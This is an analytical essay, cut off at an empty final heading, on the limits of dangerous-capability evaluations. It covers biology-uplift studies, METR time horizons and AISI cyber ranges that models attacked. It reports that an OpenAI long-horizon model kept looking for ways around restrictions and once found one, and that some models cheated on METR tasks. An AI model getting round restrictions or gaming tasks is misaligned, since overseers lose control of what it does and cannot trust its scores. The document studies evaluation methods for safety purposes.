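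The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone averaged 49.2% and novices with AI averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices may have relied on the models too little, which would mean they sometimes rejected correct answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice would do with its help, even on a written test.

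An important weakness of the study is that ten people supplied all the data on the written questions, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. They may have got more out of the models than a typical novice would, although their results suggest they still left much of the models' ability unused.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR (2026) gives for LAB-Bench.

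Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

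Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect, but reasonable evidence against a very large one.

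The individual tasks give more information. The success rates below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
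| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest advantage was in growing cells, which people with AI also did about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant.

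After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the probability of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts towards the four before it, so an early lead will often carry through to the later steps. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task is a better guide to the strength of the evidence, and it put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

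Success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, five of the nine participants who produced the virus also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with only 18% of the whole group. The danger comes from the most capable people who might attempt such a project, and an average over volunteers is little evidence of what they could do. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices should not be dismissed.

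### Why the two ratios are not comparable

The figures 4.16 and 1.42 measure different things, so comparing them does not show that about two-thirds of the benefit disappears in the laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57, of whom 10 answered the written questions | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for a task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| What counts as success | A correct answer or working design | A physical sample or measurement that meets a set standard |
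| Main ratio | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87), over all task sets | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), for a typical task |
| Kind of ratio | Apparently of odds | Of probabilities |

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is probably an odds ratio. They label its interval as one for an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy they report, from about 5% to over 17%, multiplies the probability by about three and a half and the odds by about four.

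How large a ratio of probabilities can be also depends on the starting point. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. A group that starts at 5% can improve twentyfold. Ho and Berg noticed a similar problem with a threshold that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but people without the model already scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%. Anthropic did not say whether such a score was possible.

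The choice of questions also makes a large ratio more likely in the computer study. VCT's makers wanted questions that an internet search would not answer, so novices who had only the internet were bound to score near zero. In the laboratory, the internet group could watch people demonstrate techniques, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A wrong answer in the computer study affected only that question, but a laboratory task involves many decisions and manual steps, and one bad step can ruin the sample. The AI group could therefore be better at most steps without finishing the task much more often.

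The results differ even on the same scale. As odds ratios, the trial's results for individual tasks range from 0.8 for assembling DNA to 1.8 for growing cells, all well below 4.16. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with AI would have been expected to finish, but only four did. Better models can't explain the difference either, since both studies used models of roughly the same generation. The estimates for single tasks are imprecise, but novices seem to have gained less from AI in the laboratory than at a computer.

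### Whether tacit knowledge explains the difference

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a model can't convey in text. Researchers who study biological weapons have long made this argument. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, and Kathleen Vogel have both argued that success depends on experienced people and the organisations they work in, as well as on materials and written instructions.

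Their argument is a good reason not to treat a protocol as a weapon, but it applies less directly to a novice with a chatbot. Unlike a document, a model can answer follow-up questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. State programmes also generally aimed to produce weapons in quantity, which requires much more than a single successful experiment.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for too many different things. Writing for SecureBio, they take over a distinction that earlier researchers made between three kinds:

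- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but that often remains unwritten or hard to find.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical experience.
- Communal tacit knowledge exists in the shared practices of a group whose members have different expertise.

A written test such as VCT can cover weak tacit knowledge because its questions put an expert's judgement into words, but it can't test whether someone has steady hands or whether a group works well together.

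Jia and colleagues think the time a skill takes to learn matters more. On their scale, basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing failures that no document covers takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but think critics exaggerate the difficulty of basic laboratory skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international engineering biology competition.

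Those figures only weakly support a claim about people working alone, because nearly all of these students had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence. Nobody taught its participants laboratory techniques beyond safety, yet 78% of the internet group learned to measure liquids accurately and 55% learned to grow cells. This supports the view that novices can pick up basic skills within weeks. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only such skills. The trial can't show whether that is true, because its tasks modelled only one route and few participants completed it.

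The pattern across tasks also fits poorly with the idea that physical skill was the main obstacle to uplift. AI help showed its clearest advantage in growing cells, which requires sterile technique and judging whether the cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. The AI group did worse only on assembling DNA, which involves more planning at a computer, where a model should be most useful.

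### Wrong advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this puzzle for SecureBio and the think tank RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the 77 participants with AI for the DNA task. Before doing any manual work, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. These choices require analysing the sequences but no manual skill.

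In the original analysis, 56 participants seemed to have chosen correctly because they had requested the right pieces. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 participants used a wrong combination and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on step, so the success rate at that step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

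Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 made a wrong choice beforehand, and only 17 failed after making the right choices, so a lack of manual skill can't fully explain the failures. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

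The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work, and those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Even if all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the task. That is 32%, less than twice the 18% in the internet group.

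The reanalysis also covers only one task and one group. Without the same figures for the internet group, it can't show how much the models improved or worsened people's choices. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but they used the measure that Rodriguez and colleagues found misleading. A wrong choice in a notebook also doesn't prove that the model was at fault, since some participants may have asked poor questions or ignored good answers.

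These results fit Ouagrham-Gormley's remark to Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The novices lacked the judgement to notice that a plausible answer was wrong. This is a less dependable safeguard than a lack of manual skill, because it weakens as the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on every run of a computer-based task of designing DNA fragments. Designing fragments isn't the same as choosing them from a list, but the result makes it risky to assume that models will keep making the errors they made in 2025.

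A suitable computer-based test can detect bad advice of this sort, so it isn't part of the gap that written tests share. LAB-Bench already includes questions on DNA sequences and cloning. The low success rate in the trial therefore reflects both a weakness that such tests can track from one model to the next and a practical barrier that they can't measure. The trial alone can't show how weak the uplift will be once models stop giving bad advice, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models had reported results when Rodriguez and colleagues wrote.

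### What low and high scores can show

When models score badly, the written format does little to reduce confidence in a pass. Suppose a novice can make a weapon with a model's help only if the model supplies certain knowledge and the novice manages the practical work. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attempt fails however skilled the novice is at laboratory work. A poor score on a written test of that knowledge can therefore rule the danger out, and the written format then adds almost nothing to the gap share in the formula for an aggregate pass.

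As with Anthropic's hacking exercises, a low score is reassuring only if the harm requires what the test measures, which is doubtful for LAB-Bench's questions about errors in public protocols. The user must also be unable to fill the model's gaps from other sources, and participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could consult several models.

The novices using a model usually did worse than the model alone, but not always. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. An evaluator who had treated the model's own score as the most a user could achieve would have underestimated these novices.

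Ho and Berg write that poor performance on the benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that good performance is highly ambiguous. Once a model outscores experts, its developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the knowledge. If the developer still concludes that the model is below the dangerous level, it must argue that something else would stop a novice, such as a lack of manual skill, judgement or equipment. The written tests don't measure manual skill or access to equipment, and they measure judgement only in part.

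If a model has all the knowledge needed and evaluators think practical barriers would stop a novice nine times out of ten, they are left with a 10% chance that the novice succeeds. Another written benchmark can't change that estimate, because the scores would be the same if the evaluators were overconfident and the barriers worked only half the time. The written format makes a failure very reassuring, but once a model passes, the whole danger could depend on practical barriers that the tests don't measure.

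Developers can delay this by setting harder written tasks, such as writing a complete plan. Anthropic's recent exercises use such tasks, and the low feasibility scores for reports written with Mythos 5.2 are still useful evidence. Hindustan Times reports similar results for earlier Anthropic models. Those models helped people with doctorates work faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments, but every protocol contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail.

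A serious error in a plan doesn't always stop a project, however, because people can try again. Participants in the Active Site trial could make unlimited attempts, and those who succeeded in growing cells needed a median of three with AI and four without it. Graders who read a plan once can judge whether it would work as written, but not whether its author would find the mistake after a failure. VCT tests the ability to find such mistakes, and models now do this better than most experts.

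The laboratory trial directly measures part of the barrier that written tests miss. Its pooled estimate suggests that mid-2025 models probably didn't multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by more than 2.62. This estimate applies to people with almost no experience. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from AI. They would start with many of the skills that the novices lacked.

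Even a precise measure of laboratory uplift would not be a direct measure of danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but this agreement is little reason for extra confidence because people who have read the same trial will share any misjudgement it encourages.

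The trial also left out some practical barriers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, presented the tasks separately and simplified some of them, particularly the DNA task. Participants did not have to buy equipment without attracting attention, set up a working laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The success rates therefore probably overstate what a novice could do from scratch. In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be more determined. Both groups had the same access to equipment, the second barrier that Ho and Berg identified in 2025, so the trial can't show whether AI would help anyone overcome it.

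## Short test tasks and projects that last weeks

Making a pathogen or working through a company's network can take weeks, but dangerous capability evaluations mostly use tasks that a skilled person could finish in minutes or hours. The eight-week laboratory trial was a rare exception. The value of a pass on short tasks therefore depends on how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

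### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by timing experts on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all involved software or research, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the experts as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the nth root of the product of n times), which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

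The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check for attempts that earned credit by cheating and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each length of task. It can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time. Doubling the length of a task therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task starts at ten minutes or ten hours.

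A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

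The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve fitted to the shorter tasks could mislead evaluators about the longer ones.

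### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that easy tasks set a lower limit on the estimate of a model's ability and hard tasks set an upper limit. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain to set the upper limit.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other times were estimates. Of all 228 tasks in the suite, only five took 16 hours or more.

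Suppose a model fails all five tasks, and they are a random sample of tasks of that length. At the usual 95% confidence level, its success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%. Running each task more often wouldn't help much, because the main uncertainty is whether these five are typical.

This soon made the estimates imprecise. In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

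GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was even harder to measure. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. An evaluator could have concluded from the same runs either that the model could carry out a two-week project or that it couldn't.

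Statistical choices also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20% and affected older models less. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Evaluators can therefore be more confident that horizons are growing quickly than about how long any model's horizon is.

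METR has since updated its suite with much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from it in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR is less certain how long these tasks take people.

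### An 80-hour project

Running more short tasks can't settle what a model would do on a long project. For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and somebody wants to use it for a project that would take a skilled person 80 hours, or two working weeks.

The model may have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. A 50% chance of getting through 16 hours would then mean a failure rate of about 4.2% per hour. The project is five times as long, so the chance of success would be one half to the fifth power, or about 3%.

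METR's logistic curve gives a different answer. Any model's 80% and 50% horizons determine the slope of its curve, b. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its odds of success fell from 4:1 to 1:1 as task length increased by a factor of 10.7, so b = ln 4/ln 10.7, or about 0.58. If the model with the 16-hour horizon has the same slope, its chance of completing the project, which is five times as long as that horizon, is 1/(1 + 5⁰·⁵⁸), or about 28%.

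Short tasks could help distinguish these two curves. At one hour, a constant failure rate predicts 96% success and the logistic curve predicts 83%, a difference that a few hundred one-hour tasks would reveal. But even a perfect fit on short tasks would not show that the same curve holds for longer ones. The last column below gives the success rates of a model that follows the logistic curve up to 16 hours and then has a constant failure rate, so its chance of success halves with every further 16 hours.

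| Length of task | Logistic curve throughout | Logistic curve to 16 hours, then a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83% | 83% |
| 4 hours | 69% | 69% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 80 hours | 28% | 3% |

The two models have identical success rates on tasks of 16 hours or less, so no number of those tasks can distinguish them. But one is about nine times as likely as the other to complete the project. These figures are illustrative, and real success rates may follow neither column.

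Longer test tasks reduce the disagreement between the two methods. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which is roughly what the newest results suggest, they predict success rates of 40% and 25% for the 80-hour project. But for a project of 12 working weeks, they predict 19% and 0.02%. Each improvement in the suite moves the uncertainty to longer projects, and whether that is enough depends on how long the dangerous projects are.

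Even a 3% chance of success may not be reassuring, because 23 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and attempts may be easy to repeat and unlikely to attract attention. But trying again won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. GPT-5's results suggest that both kinds of failure are common, since it failed some tasks every time and others only sometimes. A model can therefore be dangerous on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, which is a convenient point on the curve to measure.

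### Why long tasks are scarce

Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is expensive. If three people each attempt an 80-hour project, METR has to pay for 240 hours of skilled work. Thirty such projects would take 7,200 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work for one person, and failed attempts would not contribute to the measured length. Estimating the times is much cheaper, but evaluators then can't tell whether a task estimated at 80 hours would take 50 hours or 150.

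The second difficulty is scoring. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Few projects that last weeks are like this. Lee points out that in real workplaces the goals may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. A human expert can grade such a project, but this costs more and makes the scores less consistent.

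Running the model also takes time. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts, which should take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to examine suspicious attempts. With longer tasks, each restart wastes more work and reviewers have more to read. A developer that wants to release a model soon therefore has a reason to use shorter tasks.

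Well before its new suite appeared, METR (2026) wrote in a progress report for February 2026 that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it would have to build much longer ones.

### What appears only over long runs

A long project differs from a series of short ones because later work depends on what was learned earlier. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Short tests rarely show whether a model can build up this kind of knowledge and still use it days later.

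A model's ability to recover from errors can matter more than how often it makes them. Suppose the 80-hour project consists of twenty four-hour pieces, and the model has a 69% chance of completing each, as in the table. The chance that it gets all twenty right the first time is about 0.06%. If it notices its failures and can attempt each piece up to three times, the chance rises to 55%, assuming the attempts are independent. That is probably too high for a real model, since some failures would recur on every attempt. A suite of four-hour tasks would give the model the same score whether or not it could recover in this way.

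A person can also help a model recover from its mistakes. Someone who divides a project into pieces, checks each result and sends failures back needs only a model that is good at short tasks. Short tests are well suited to measuring this danger, and a model's poor performance on long tasks would give little protection against it. But the person must be able to recognise a bad result, and many novices in the laboratory trial apparently could not.

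Longer projects often require coordination too. Lee notes that real tasks are frequently connected to other tasks and involve other people. They also increasingly involve several agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A test that gives one agent one short task can't measure how well several agents would divide up a large project. Multi-step attacks on simulated networks test some of these abilities, though they have their own limitations.

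OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff used it under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and in one case it found one after about an hour. A half-hour test would have recorded no breach, the same result as for the earlier models.

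Two other problems depended on the length of a run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Steps that each looked acceptable could also lead, together, to something the user would not have approved. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then restored limited access, and says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

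OpenAI's account mainly describes what the model tended to do rather than what it could do, but the two are hard to separate here because the persistence that caused the trouble also let the model succeed where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI doesn't say how often the problems occurred, and no outsider has checked the account. It is still a clear example of a shared gap, because more tests of the existing type would probably have missed the same behaviour. OpenAI could write better tests only after seeing the failures in use.

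### Tidy tasks and messy work

Short, tidy tasks can also make a model look more capable than it would be in practice. In its original paper, published in March 2025, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every automatic check and still be too poorly written or documented for anyone to use.

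The November 2026 update suggests that this weakness persists in much stronger models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its own researchers might use, and its staff found none of them good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR still has too few tasks of this kind to tell how quickly models are getting better at them.

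Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard it expects of employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks assigned by the company's staff that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these figures, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI was shorter than about four hours, while the best models' horizon on METR's suite was about a working week. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

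Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts 80% horizons at about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR's human times describe someone new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would be three to four times as long as Naam's figures for real tasks. The comparison is rough because Naam took the longer horizons from a general capability index, not from direct measurements by METR.

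Workplace data can mislead in other ways. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the success rates understate progress. Unlike an employee, an attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network has little inside knowledge, like the people METR times, so the tenfold correction may not apply. An attacker can also choose a project that suits the model's strengths.

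Messiness therefore protects against harm more in some projects than in others. In hacking, an agent often finds out at once whether a step has worked, which makes the work more like METR's tidy tasks. METR's software horizons are a poor guide to biology, where an experiment may take days to fail and the reason may be unclear. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

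As with written biology tests, a model's failure on tidy tasks is reassuring. But once it succeeds on most of them, its developer can call it safe only by arguing that it would fail at a real project because the work is messier. That argument has some support today, but it may not last. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

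## Simulated targets, missing defenders and missing attackers

Hacking suits short, tidy tests better than most work does. The bigger problem is that the target is usually a simulation nobody defends. The model also works without a criminal or spy to choose the target and direct the attack. The lack of defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but testing it without human attackers can hide what people could do with its help.

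### From puzzles to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has long used capture-the-flag challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that traditional challenges also represent defensive monitoring poorly.

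AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four sub-networks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without passwords and must work through 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

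In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI then received a newer version. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer version finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. An earlier count for GPT-5.5 was two of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a firm comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one between them would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

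Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed all 32. If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that failed at the first step. But a moderately skilled attacker might need to help Opus 4.6 past only a few obstacles.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came first. When a model fails partway through a long chain of steps, its score gives no evidence of how it would do on the steps it never reached. By May, the newer version had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

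Models also do better when they are allowed more computation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Multiplying the amount of computation by the same factor raised performance by a similar amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. AISI stopped Mythos Preview's attempts at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and expects the model would have done better with more.

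### What The Last Ones left out

AISI said its range lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms, all of which real networks often have. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI reported the same omissions in its ranges. Ghanem had described plans in February 2025 to include defensive tools, so their absence persisted for well over a year after AISI had recognised it.

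The ranges also started with the attacker already inside the network, so a model could score full marks without showing that it could break in.

Finally, The Last Ones had a route to the goal deliberately built in. This made the range easier to score but meant a model only had to find weaknesses that somebody had put there. A real network may have no such route, and an attacker can waste days looking for one.

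### Zero Energy

AISI addressed some of these limitations in Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its protections, which include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically guards individual machines. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and deliberately planted no route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

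The range took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

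GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The figure of about five hours in press headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models were given only the objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

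Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks because all 12 runs used the same design, including its mistakes. One setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The models therefore did not have to break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

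Zero Energy is also smaller than a typical company's network and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Both made the range easier to attack. The lack of users and old systems may have made it harder, since employees make mistakes and old systems often have known weaknesses. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

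### What defenders could change

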